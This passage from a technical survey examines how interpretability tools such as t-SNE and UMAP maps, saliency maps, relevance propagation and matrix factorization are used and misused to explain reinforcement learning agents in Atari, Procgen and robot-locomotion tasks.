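Zhang and colleagues also used the clusters to form and test a hypothesis. In Jumper, the agent looks for a carrot with the help of an on-screen radar. Screens without a visible carrot appeared in the clusters for reaching a carrot, which suggested that the radar mattered and the visible carrot didn't. To test this, they erased the carrot from a screen in one of these clusters, and it stayed in the same cluster. The intervention covered only one screen and tested its cluster label, not the agent's next move.

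Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents organize situations by meaning without outside help, but their evidence is mixed. The map of the plain PPO agent, which had no outside help, had no clear clusters. The modified agent's map had clear clusters, but they acknowledge that the joint training makes these denser. They do show that an agent can have readable clusters without losing performance.

### Phases of a walking robot

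Two studies from 2026 look for patterns over time. Walking repeats a cycle of phases, such as pushing off and landing. In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) looked for such phases in a policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated cheetah with six powered joints. They recorded five runs of 1,000 steps and used UMAP to map the 17 numbers that describe the robot's posture and speed to two dimensions. They used 15 neighbours per point and a minimum distance of 0.1, which controls how tightly points can pack. They then clustered the points on the two-dimensional map.

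The analysis used ten clusters because, when every number from 2 to 20 was tried, ten made the next cluster easiest to predict from the current one. Unpredictability was measured by *conditional entropy*, an average over clusters weighted by the number of steps in each. For each of nine clusters, more than 70% of the steps led to the same next cluster. From cluster 7, for example, 250 of 251 steps went to cluster 8.

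The exception was cluster 5, in which the cheetah was leaving the ground. Of its 546 steps, 276 led straight back to cluster 0, where a normal stride begins, and 244 led to cluster 6, where an extra landing and jump begins. The entropy of these transitions was about 1.25 bits, more than that of a coin toss, compared with 0.04 bits for cluster 7. The cheetah leaned further back when it went on to cluster 6. A simple model fitted to the policy's actions suggested that how fast the body was tipping mattered more in those steps, but this is a correlation, and Yasui and colleagues did not test it by changing the tipping speed.

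The study describes these phases as something the policy has acquired internally, but its map plots the cheetah's postures rather than the network's activations. A wind-up toy that repeated one fixed sequence of leg movements would also trace a loop on this kind of map. The study is good evidence that the cheetah's movement has phases, but it doesn't show whether the network represents them.

The follow-up, *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, fixed two problems. Two similar postures can lead to different movements, so the new method described each step by its state, action, next state and next action. Conditional entropy is also low when the clusters are so coarse that most steps stay in the same one, because "no change" is then a safe prediction. The method therefore also scored the clusters, from 0 to 1, on how often steps left them and how consistently those steps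 went to the same next cluster.

| Robot | Clusters, old method | Clusters, new method | Score, old method | Score, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6.0 | 10.3 | 0.174 | 0.462 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.0 | 7.7 | 0.775 | 0.846 |
| Walker2D | 6.3 | 12.3 | 0.007 | 0.023 |

These are averages over ten random seeds. Part of the improvement comes from the design of the new method, which uses the score to choose the number of clusters and includes the next step in each point's description, making the next cluster easier to predict. The Ant result still looks like real progress. The score for Walker2D, a two-legged robot, more than tripled but remained close to zero, so calling its clusters phases seems premature.

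The follow-up also showed that a common measure of cluster quality can be misleading. The *silhouette score* runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. For Ant, the score fell from 0.474 to 0.422 with the new method, even though the transitions became more regular. The steps of a walk lie along a continuous path, so dividing the path into more clusters brings neighbouring clusters closer together and lowers the score.

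### Different data, identical maps

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma give the most precise results on what a t-SNE map can hide. They start from the fact that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves $p_{j|i}$ unchanged.

Suppose one screen has two neighbours at squared distances 1 and 4, so the second is twice as far away as the first. With σ = 1, the two exponentials are $e^{-0.5}$ and $e^{-2}$, and the shares are 0.82 and 0.18. Adding 100 to every squared distance in the data changes these two to 101 and 104, so the second neighbour is only about 1.015 times as far away as the first. The exponentials become $e^{-50.5}$ and $e^{-52}$. Both have shrunk by the same factor, $e^{-50}$, which cancels in the fraction, so the shares are still 0.82 and 0.18. Since the shares don't change, the search for σ gives the same width. The old and new data therefore have the same t-SNE solutions.

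An easy way to construct such data is to add one dimension for each point, in which that point's coordinate is √50 and every other point's is 0. Any two points then differ by √50 in two of the new dimensions, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance.

Bergam and colleagues use this to prove that for any clustered data set there is another with exactly the same t-SNE solutions and a silhouette score as close to zero as we like. Even a map with perfect clusters (a silhouette score of 1) can therefore come from data that barely cluster. They built such a data set to match a real one of 2,638 blood cells, and the two maps were almost indistinguishable.

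Nearly identical data sets can also produce completely different maps. Bergam and colleagues showed this by starting with 200 points that were all the same distance apart and making carefully chosen changes of at most 1% to the squared distances.

This is a limited concern for someone mapping an agent. The impostor dataset preserves the order of the distances, and therefore each point's nearest neighbours, and loses only the strength of the separation. Ignoring a constant shift in squared distances can even help, because independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to each of them. The exact result also does not apply when PCA comes first, as it did for Zahavy and colleagues. However, in tests with PCA, Bergam and colleagues still obtained similar maps from data with very different degrees of clustering.

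### One extra point, and points that vanish

Adding a single point to a dataset can remove the separation between clusters in a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters cleanly. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the separation disappeared. A PCA plot of the same data hardly changed.

This happens because the centre of high-dimensional data is closer to most points than they are to each other. If each of 2,000 coordinates has a variance of 1, two points from the same cluster are at a squared distance of about 4,000, because the scatter of each point contributes 2,000. The centre has no scatter, so its squared distance from any point is only about 2,000 plus a quarter of the squared distance between the two cluster centres. Unless the clusters are very far apart, a point added at the centre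 becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point, and t-SNE favours maps that keep them all close to it. One such point affected UMAP less, but several could still change the shapes of its clusters.

t-SNE has the opposite problem with outliers, which it places too close to other points. However far a point is from the rest, its shares $p_{j|i}$ still add up to 1, so it is always pulled towards other points. Bergam and colleagues prove that for large data sets, no t-SNE solution can separate a point from the others by a gap of more than about 3.3 times the spread of those others. In their experiments, the gap was rarely more than 0.2 times the spread. In one test on financial data with 50 fraudulent cases out of 5,050, PCA kept most of the fraudulent cases apart, while t-SNE mixed them with the legitimate ones. UMAP also hid outliers, often deep inside a cluster.

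The most important screens for an agent may be outliers, such as the one time in 10,000 that a robot loses its balance. A t-SNE map is a bad place to look for them. It is better to calculate how far each screen is from its 15th-nearest neighbour in the full set of activations and examine those with the largest distances.

UMAP and t-SNE can also split continuous data into separate clusters. De Bodt and colleagues mapped 20,300 cells from lab-grown brain tissue of different ages, up to 120 days. The data had a clear progression with age, but UMAP and especially t-SNE broke it into clusters. Oxygen in Seaquest also falls gradually, so clusters for high and low oxygen don't prove that the network switches between two modes.

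### What no flat map can keep

Better software would solve some of these problems, but part of the difficulty is that a point on a flat page can be the nearest neighbour of at most six others. In Bergam and colleagues' example, one point is the nearest neighbour of nearly 400 others, so any flat map of those data must get most of these relationships wrong.

Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) turn this into a general result in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*. They represent the data as a graph with a link between each pair of neighbours. A map preserves the graph if, for some distance r, every linked pair is less than r apart and every unlinked pair is at least αr apart. With α = 1, a reader could recover the whole graph from the map. Smaller values of α allow some overlap between the two ranges of distances.

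They prove that for more than 82 points, all but a tiny fraction of possible graphs need at least this many dimensions:

$$d \geq \frac{\log n - 2\log 2}{2\log(8/\alpha)}$$

The bound grows with n, so no fixed number of dimensions is enough for data sets of every size. The bound holds even for spaces with unusual geometry. Snoeck and colleagues prove similar bounds for graphs in which every point has only a few neighbours, and for data with clear clusters.

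The bound grows slowly, though, and is only about 2.5 for 120,000 points and α = 1. A flat page counts as at least 3 on the theorem's measure of dimension, so the formula alone doesn't rule out a faithful map of Zahavy and colleagues' data. The requirement is much stricter in ordinary flat space, where the number of dimensions needed for α = 1 grows in proportion to the number of points for almost all graphs. But in most possible graphs a typical point is linked to half of the others, and an agent's activations are unlikely to look like that. The theorem is a reason to measure how many neighbours a particular map has lost.

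### Keeping 95% of the variance and losing the decision

A two-dimensional PCA plot can leave out the direction that determines an agent's actions. Suppose a network's activations have three independent coordinates, with variances of 50, 45 and 5, and the agent goes left when the third is negative and right when it is positive. The plot shows only the first two coordinates, which hold 95% of the total variance. If we colour it by action, the two colours will be evenly mixed everywhere. Someone could conclude that this layer has nothing to do with the choice of action, when it determines the choice completely.

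PCA can drop a direction that the next layer weights heavily, because it ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. t-SNE has the same problem. It starts from distances, and the third direction contributes on average only 5% of each squared distance, so screens with opposite actions will often be neighbours. A missing cluster is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the information.

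A direct remedy in a DQN is to subtract the output weights for "left" from those for "right" and plot the activations along the resulting direction. Each screen's position along this direction equals the difference between the two Q-values, apart from a constant. The PCA step in the procedure above can be tested in a similar way, by rebuilding the 512 activations from the 50 numbers that PCA kept, feeding them through the last layer, and counting how often the preferred action changes. If it changes often, the map has lost information that the policy uses.

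### Checking a map

The map is worth drawing with at least five random seeds, several perplexities and a random half of the screens. Clusters may move around, but a claim about which screens belong together should hold in all the versions. De Bodt and colleagues recommend starting from an informative arrangement, such as the PCA plot, rather than a random one. This also makes repeated runs more alike, so agreement between runs that start from the same arrangement is weaker evidence. The number of clusters needs the same test. Yasui and colleagues found ten phases in HalfCheetah, while in the follow-up the same method found an average of 8.0 over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.8.

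One way to check the map is to compare each screen's 15 nearest neighbours in the full activations with its 15 nearest on the map, and count how many appear in both lists. With 120,000 screens, a random map would preserve almost none of these neighbours. The count should exclude frames from the same few seconds of play, since these are neighbours in any reasonable map and would inflate the result. Colouring each point by its overlap shows which regions of the map to trust.

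When an expected cluster is missing from a t-SNE or UMAP map, the problem may be in either of the method's two stages, which are working out which points are neighbours and placing them on the page. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) measure the first stage separately, without drawing a map. Each screen needs a label, such as whether the submarine carries a diver. *Precision* is the share of a screen's total link strength that goes to screens with the same label, and *recall* measures how much of its own group it is linked to. If a screen has 15 equally strong links and 12 go to screens with the same label, its precision is 0.8. If both measures are high but the map shows no cluster, the cluster was lost during placement. If precision is low, no placement based on those links could have shown the cluster clearly, though a different perplexity might.

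It is better to cluster the full activations, or the 50 PCA coordinates, and use the map only to display the result. De Bodt and colleagues clustered their Wikipedia data on the two-dimensional map, but they warn that those clusters are only for labelling the map and should not be used in later analysis. Yasui and colleagues also clustered on the two-dimensional map, because distances can become uninformative in high dimensions. Their original states have only 17 dimensions, so clustering those as well would be an easy check.

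Researchers can check whether training created the clusters by applying the same procedure to the raw pixels of the screens and to the activations of an untrained network with the same design and random parameters. If the clusters appear there too, training didn't create them. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison with 50,000 states per game. They measured how much the screens in each cluster differed, pixel by pixel, from the cluster's average image, and how often the agent changed cluster from one step to the next.

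| Game | Pixel distance, untrained | Pixel distance, trained | Chance of changing cluster, untrained | Chance of changing cluster, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | 77.1 | 100.0 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Jumper | 104.6 | 110.3 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Ninja | 87.6 | 141.5 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

In all three games, screens within the trained network's clusters looked less alike than those within the untrained network's, as we would expect if training groups screens by something other than appearance. The difference was large in Ninja, at 62%, and small in Jumper, at 5%. These figures weight all eight clusters equally, regardless of size, so a few small clusters of near-identical screens could lower the untrained network's figure. The second measure also fits this explanation in FruitBot and Jumper, where the trained network's clusters lasted much longer, but training barely changed it in Ninja.

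## Showing which inputs move a decision or a value estimate

A saliency map tries to show which parts of a single screen the network's output depends on, with the most influential patches brightest. A map of activations can't show this because it represents each screen as a single point. The output may be the probability of an action, a single Q-value or the value estimate V, and each can give a different saliency map for the same screen.

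Papers often describe an agent as "attending to" the bright patches. In most of them, this means only that the agent's output is sensitive to those parts of the input.

### Gradients

The simplest method uses derivatives. If f(x) is the output and $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel i, the saliency of that pixel is

$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The method is exactly defined, and it is fast because one backward pass through the network computes all these derivatives. But a derivative describes only the effect of very small input changes. Suppose a Seaquest agent's value estimate rises with the oxygen level up to half a tank and stays flat above that. At three quarters of a tank, the gradient is zero and the oxygen bar looks unimportant, although emptying the tank would change the estimate a lot.

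Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) also point out, in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, that changing the pixels in the direction of the gradient tends to produce an image unlike any real screen. A gradient map can therefore be bright because the network is sensitive to patterns that never occur in the game.

Grad-CAM, a popular variant, uses gradients to weight the outputs of a late layer of filters, which makes the maps coarser and smoother. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (Weitkamp et al., 2019) applied it to several Atari agents. In the shooting game BeamRider, one agent's map was moderately bright along the path of its laser just before a hit. Weitkamp et al. suggest that the agent may know it will hit the target, but the map can't show whether it does or is simply responding to bright lines on the screen.

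### Blurring one patch at a time

Perturbation methods change part of the input and measure how the output changes. Covering a patch with a grey square adds edges and a colour that may themselves affect the network, so Greydanus and colleagues blur the patch instead. Blurring makes the position of a ball, for example, uncertain.

1. Make a blurred copy of the current frame, which is 80 × 80 grey pixels.
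2. Blend the copy into the original around one location, using a bell-shaped mask with a standard deviation of 5 pixels.
3. Feed the result to the network and record its *logits*, the numbers that it converts into action probabilities, and its value estimate.
4. Repeat this at every fifth pixel in each direction, or 256 locations, and stretch the resulting 16 × 16 grid of scores over the frame.

With I for the original frame, I′ for the partly blurred one and $\pi_u$ for the list of logits, the two scores for a location are

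$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I')\|^2 \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(V(I) - V(I')\big)^2$$

Suppose three actions have logits (2.0, 1.0, 0.5). To get the probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. If blurring one patch changes the logits to (1.6, 1.3, 0.5), the probabilities become 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16, and the policy score is ½(0.4² + 0.3² + 0²) = 0.125.

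Suppose that blurring another patch adds 1 to all three logits. The score is ½(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5, twelve times as high. Yet the action probabilities don't change, because all three exponentials grow by the same factor, which cancels. The brightest spot on a policy map can therefore have no effect on the policy. Using the probabilities instead of the logits would avoid this, but Greydanus and colleagues preferred the logits because they gave sharper maps.

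In a DQN, Q-values take the place of the logits, and shifts like this are routine because anything that makes the whole situation better or worse raises or lowers all the Q-values together.

### Explaining one action

*Object saliency* scores whole objects. As Atrey, Clary and Jensen describe it in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), a program finds each object by matching it against a small template image, masks it, and measures how far the Q-value of the chosen action falls. This comes closer to explaining that action, but the score also changes when all the Q-values move together.

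*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a chess position in which White's best move is to trap Black's queen and rook with a bishop. Older methods mark White's queen as important because removing it lowers the value of every move, even though it plays no part in the trap. They can also mark a black pawn as important because removing it makes a different move more attractive, even though this doesn't change the value of the bishop move.

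Their method, SARFA, has a term for each of these cases. The first term, Δp, is the fall in the chosen action's probability, where the probabilities come from applying the same exponential formula to the Q-values. The second term looks at the other actions alone, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and uses the KL divergence D to measure how much these shares change. The final score is

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1+D}$$

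This is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low if either of them is low.

We can apply it to the three numbers above, treating them as Q-values. The first blur lowers the chosen action's probability from 0.63 to 0.48, so Δp is about 0.15. The other two actions' shares of the remaining probability go from 0.62 and 0.38 to 0.69 and 0.31, which gives D ≈ 0.01 and K ≈ 0.99. The score is about 0.25. Adding 1 to all three Q-values doesn't change the probabilities, so Δp and the score are both 0.

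| Score | (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) → (1.6, 1.3, 0.5) | Adding 1 to all three |
|---|---|---|
| Greydanus and colleagues | 0.125 | 1.5 |
| Object saliency | 0.4 | −1 |
| SARFA | 0.25 | 0 |

The units differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.

Puri and colleagues asked three strong chess players to mark the pieces that mattered in 100 puzzles. SARFA separated the marked pieces from the others with an AUC of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This score measures agreement with human experts, but a chess program could choose the same move for other reasons.

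Puri and colleagues note that removing pieces can't reveal that an empty square matters. They also note that removing things one at a time misses features that can substitute for each other. If a Pong agent could read the ball's height from either the ball or the opponent's paddle, hiding either one alone might change nothing, so both would look unimportant.

### Do the maps depend on the network?

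A saliency map of a trained network should change if we destroy what the network has learned. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) tests five perturbation methods this way, using DQN agents for four games and 1,000 states per game. It replaces the network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting with the output layer, and compares each new map with the original.

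Most of the methods passed, but the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues did not. Its maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer turns the activations into Q-values. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference. The maps depended far more on the output layer when the method scored only the chosen action's Q-value instead of all of them.

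A little algebra suggests why. Let Δh be the change a blur causes in the last hidden layer, and W the output layer's weights. The score is then ½‖WΔh‖². If the entries of W are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ², and there are m actions, the score averages ½mσ²‖Δh‖². So a map made with a random output layer mainly shows where blurring changes the hidden layer, and the original map probably shows much the same thing.

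Passing the test is only a minimum, since a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. Huber and colleagues therefore added an *insertion test*. They began with a screen that was all black or all random noise and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the screen, starting with the most salient. If the map is right, the network's output for the original action should recover quickly, and the area under the curve of that output should be large. They measured the action's Q-value, which mostly reflects how good the situation is, and its *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the situation's overall value. These are their average areas for Pac-Man:

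| Saliency method | Q-value, from black | Q-value, from noise | Advantage, from black | Advantage, from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black circles | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blurred circles | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

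When the covering squares were changed from black to grey, the simplest method went from the best result in the first column to worse than a random map. The opposite happened in the second column. No method did well in all four columns. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat every method in the main comparison when Huber and colleagues measured the advantage from a noise background. A perturbation map shows how sensitive an agent is to one kind of change to its input, so anyone presenting a map should say which kind they used and why it is relevant.

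The difference between Q-value and advantage is visible in the maps that Huber and colleagues looked at. None of the SARFA maps marked the score display, while maps from the other methods often did. The score is a good indicator of how well the game is going but is little help in choosing which way to move.

The insertion test also involves judgement. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of medical images, notes that such tests still depend on how large the changed patches are, what replaces them and which output the tester records. Nobody knows the true reasons for a deep network's decision, so there is no known answer to check an explanation against. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) proposes testing saliency methods on a simulated Atari console whose workings are fully known and through which gradients can flow. This can expose a bad method, but it can't confirm that a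 map of an agent is correct, because the agent's own computation remains unknown.

### The Pong "kill shot"

Greydanus and colleagues trained a Pong agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, they first thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

As the ball approached, the saliency map was bright around the agent's paddle and almost dark around the ball. After the shot, only the ball was bright. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had overfitted to this opponent by learning a precise series of moves, which works because the ball and the opponent behave deterministically.

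The ball may also be dark because this agent's network has a memory and the method blurs only the current frame. The network could still have the ball's position and speed from earlier frames, in which case blurring the ball now would change little even if the agent was tracking it closely. Greydanus and colleagues also shrank the numbers in the memory by 1% and found that this affected the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle, but they add that any disturbance might matter most at that moment. A better test would be to move the ball during a game, or change the opponent, and see whether the agent still returns the shot.

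Experiments on other Pong agents support the claim of overfitting but suggest a different cause. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes agents that trained against an opponent whose paddle always followed the ball. They often scored 21 points, the maximum. The agents did no better than random play against a person or an opponent that followed the ball only part of the time, probably because they used the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to where the ball was.

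*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) pairs this kind of experiment with importance maps. The maps were bright on the ball and both paddles. With the enemy hidden, the same agent could no longer return the ball. The maps had correctly marked the enemy as important, but the natural explanation, that the agent was aiming the ball past it, was wrong.

Some interpretations of these maps are easier to check. In MsPacman, the maps of weak agents did not highlight the ghosts that the agents should have avoided. Greydanus and colleagues therefore examined the rewards and found that agents received no penalty when a ghost caught them. However, they tested their interpretations by experiment only on agents they had trained to copy a planted hint.

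### Forty-six claims, three experiments

That was common at the time. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, from 11 of the papers, that relied on saliency maps. In all 46, the researchers took the bright areas as a sign of what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain the agent's behaviour. Only 3 of the claims were backed by more direct experimental evidence. In one of those cases, the researchers suspected that the agent had memorized a path Pac-Man followed in training. They added a pellet next to the path, and the agent left it uneaten, which supported their suspicion.

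Atrey and colleagues recommend a template for making claims about saliency testable: *objects X are salient, so the agent has learned representation R, which results in behaviour B*. A popular claim about Breakout then becomes "The bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which results in it moving the paddle to hit the ball there." With X, R and B filled in, an experimenter knows what to change or measure. If the claim is correct, the agent should aim at the tunnel's new place when we move it.

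Atrey and colleagues give an example of a claim that fails this standard. In a study of Seaquest, Zahavy and colleagues wrote that a diver was noticed but "misunderstood as an enemy and being shot at". Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could show that the agent had *not* misunderstood. The agent might shoot at divers because it confuses them with enemies, because it shoots at everything in that part of the screen, or because shooting carries no penalty. The saliency map would be bright on the diver in all three cases.

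The claim can be tested if it is revised to say that the agent shoots at both divers and enemies because the network has one representation for them. Replacing a diver with an enemy in the same position should then leave the agent's actions almost unchanged. If the agent starts shooting much more often, the revised claim is false.

### Moving bricks, scores and enemies

Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of their own using ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter edit the game's state directly. Unlike blurring the screen, editing the state produces images that the game could draw itself. They made gradient, perturbation and object saliency maps for each test.

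In *Breakout*, the researchers slid the whole brick pattern sideways. If the agent recognizes tunnels wherever they appear, the saliency on the tunnel should move with it. Instead, the saliency grew weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, the researchers also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the saliency pattern still did not carry over. The saliency depended on where the tunnel was, so it can't be evidence that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels in general. The agent could still have learned to aim at tunnels in the places where it usually digs them. Ruling that out would require recording both the saliency and where the agent sends the ball after the bricks move.

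In saliency maps for *Amidar*, a maze game, the score display was often as bright as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to 0 every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. Each change reduced the agent's rewards to some degree, usually because the agent died earlier, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. For object saliency, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, so even the largest correlation accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

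This result partly supports the saliency maps. They marked the score as important, and altering the score did change how the agent played. But the maps could not show how the agent used the score, or whether displaying it helped or hurt the agent's play.

The third hypothesis was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they get closer, because the agent has learned to avoid them. Across 1,000 frames, object saliency had no consistent relation to distance. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlations with distance for the five enemies were between −0.06 and 0.04. With perturbation saliency, nearer enemies did score slightly higher in ordinary play, with correlations of −0.19 to −0.32. But when the experimenters set the distances, the correlations were between −0.13 and 0.13, with no consistent direction. Something else that varies during play, such as the enemy's position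 in the maze, probably produced the pattern in ordinary play.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for exploring but poor for explaining. In the 2022 version of their benchmark, Huber and colleagues add that when a hypothesis fails this kind of test, we don't know whether the map was faulty or the person misread it. Each claim also takes a lot of manual work to test.

### Saliency profiles over training

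In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025; revised journal version 2026) try to answer this criticism. They add up the saliency of each object over a fixed set of 50 screens, instead of interpreting a few striking frames. They track these totals through training and compare agents that differ in one known respect, then check whether the agents' behaviour differs as expected from the totals.

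Their main saliency method is *layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP. It treats the network's output as relevance and passes it backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that feed it in proportion to their contributions. If a unit with relevance 6 gets two thirds of its input from one unit and one third from another, those units receive 4 and 2. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) had already used LRP to follow the total relevance of a game agent's paddle from step to step as a ball fell towards it.

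Beylier and colleagues compute the share of an object o as

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x)\,R^{(k)}_o(x)$$

Here X is the set of screens, and S contains the most relevant units of the last hidden layer, enough to cover 90% of the relevance. $R_k$ is the relevance of unit k to the output, and $R^{(k)}_o$ is the fraction of that unit's relevance assigned to the pixels of o. If two units have relevances of 0.6 and 0.4, and the ball receives half of the first unit's relevance and a quarter of the second's, the ball's share is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4.

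**Breakout.** The experiment used ten agents for each of four algorithms. Early on, all the agents' profiles shifted from the bricks and the score towards the ball and the paddle, before performance improved much. The profiles later diverged, and the bricks' share rose to about 60% in the agents trained with DQN and its relative QR-DQN, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. The final scores don't show this difference, because QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached about 400.

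The profiles suggest that changing the bricks' appearance would harm some agents but not others. When Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and a wall, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any agent.

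They also traced part of the cause to the *replay buffer*, where DQN and QR-DQN store past experiences and train on them repeatedly. Larger buffers raised the bricks' share from about 25% to about 60%, and DQN agents with smaller buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents. Still, this is much better evidence than a heatmap, because both the profile and the weakness changed when one part of the training was changed.

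Beylier and colleagues built two versions of Pong with a second ball. In one, the second ball brought no reward. In the other, hitting it earned a point and missing it lost one. The profiles of 50 agents per version were almost fully separated, scoring 0.97 on a scale from 0 (the groups overlap) to 1 (fully separated). Agents in the first version had a larger share on the original ball, and those in the second on the new one.

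In 100 trials in which an agent could reach only one of the balls, the 20 agents tested from each version most often hit the ball with the larger share in their profiles. Agents for which the second ball was worthless still hit it sometimes, and it kept some share in their profiles. The match is encouraging, but the reward could have produced the profile and the preference separately. A stronger test would be whether, among agents trained with the same rewards, those with a larger share on one ball also chose it more often.

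The third set of experiments used a simulated arm with 26 muscles that presses whichever of four buttons matches the colour on a screen. The agent receives images and *proprioception*, meaning the angles, speeds and forces of its own body. Agents trained with fixed buttons depended more on proprioception than on vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that these agents had memorized where the buttons were, so they trained ten more with buttons that shifted by 10 cm at random. The buttons made up a larger share of the new agents' profiles (p = 0.009).

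This is the weakest of the three results. The agents trained with moving buttons barely learned the task, scoring −4.5 on average against 76.4 for those trained with fixed buttons, so the two groups differed in skill as well as in what they needed to see. A direct test of the memorization claim would have been to move the buttons for the agents trained with fixed ones and count how often they missed.

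### Other saliency methods and hand-made labels

Beylier and colleagues repeated most of this with three other methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and a version of the blur method. The main patterns in Breakout and Pong appeared again, though the shares varied. For example, SmoothGrad gave the bricks a larger share in A2C and PPO agents than the other methods did. For the arm, they repeated the test only with gradients. The buttons' share was again larger when the buttons moved, but the difference was inconclusive.

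These repeats are less independent than they seem, because all three measure how the input affects the last hidden layer rather than an output. The blur version therefore ignores the output layer, a more severe form of the fault that Huber and colleagues found in the original. In A2C and PPO, the policy and the value estimate also share that hidden layer, so these scores don't show which of the two an object influences. The recoloured bricks support the Breakout finding better than more maps of this kind would.

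The profiles also depend on someone defining the objects beforehand. For the Atari games, Beylier and colleagues took the positions of moving objects from the console's memory and marked fixed objects by hand. Anything without a label gets no share, so a profile for Pong can include the ball and the paddle but not the distance between them or the ball's speed, which may be what the policy uses. The labelled screens must also show every object with no overlaps, which excludes some of the moments when a ball touches a paddle.

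LRP placed most of the relevance on labelled objects, which is one reason Beylier and colleagues preferred it. The other three methods placed more than 60% on the background. Relevance is easier to add up on a sharp map, but sharpness isn't evidence that LRP is more accurate. Some of the background relevance may belong to unlabelled things or may have spread past the edges of labelled objects.

An object's size also affects its share. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in their Pong game, its share was much larger even before training, when the agent had learned nothing about balls. Comparing the bricks' share between two algorithms on the same 50 screens is reasonable, because the bricks are the same size for both. Comparing the bricks' share with the ball's is much riskier, because the wall of bricks covers far more of the screen.

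## Reducing internal activity to a few features and editing them

The saliency profiles of Beylier and colleagues cover only objects labelled beforehand. Researchers can instead start from the activations, look for a few patterns that account for most of them, and work out what each pattern responds to. They can then change a pattern inside the network and see whether the agent plays differently.

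### Factoring one layer of a CoinRun agent

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues reduced the internal activity of an agent that plays CoinRun to a few features and edited them. The agent has to get past enemies, buzzsaws and chasms to reach a coin at the end of the level. The coin is the only reward, so the value estimate is roughly the agent's chance of reaching it.

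Each filter in the network produces a *channel*, a grid with one activation for each position on the screen. Hilton and colleagues worked with the third of five layers of filters, which has 32 channels, because they found the other layers much harder to interpret.

*Non-negative matrix factorization*, or NMF, reduces these channels to a handful of features. It starts from a table A of activations from a few thousand screens, with one row for each position on each screen and one column for each channel. It then looks for two smaller tables, with no negative entries, whose product is close to A:

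$$A \approx WH, \qquad W \geq 0,\; H \geq 0$$

Each row of H is a feature, a fixed mixture of channels, and W gives the strength of each feature at each position. Suppose three channels have activations (4, 3, 2) at some position, and the features are (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0). The position then contains 4 of the first feature and 3 of the second. Unlike PCA components, features can only add up and never cancel. The researchers named a feature by looking at the patches of screen where it was strongest.

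They got better results by factoring *attributions* instead of activations, because an activation can be large without affecting the output. If F(a) is the value estimate computed from the layer's activations a, the attribution is

$$a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

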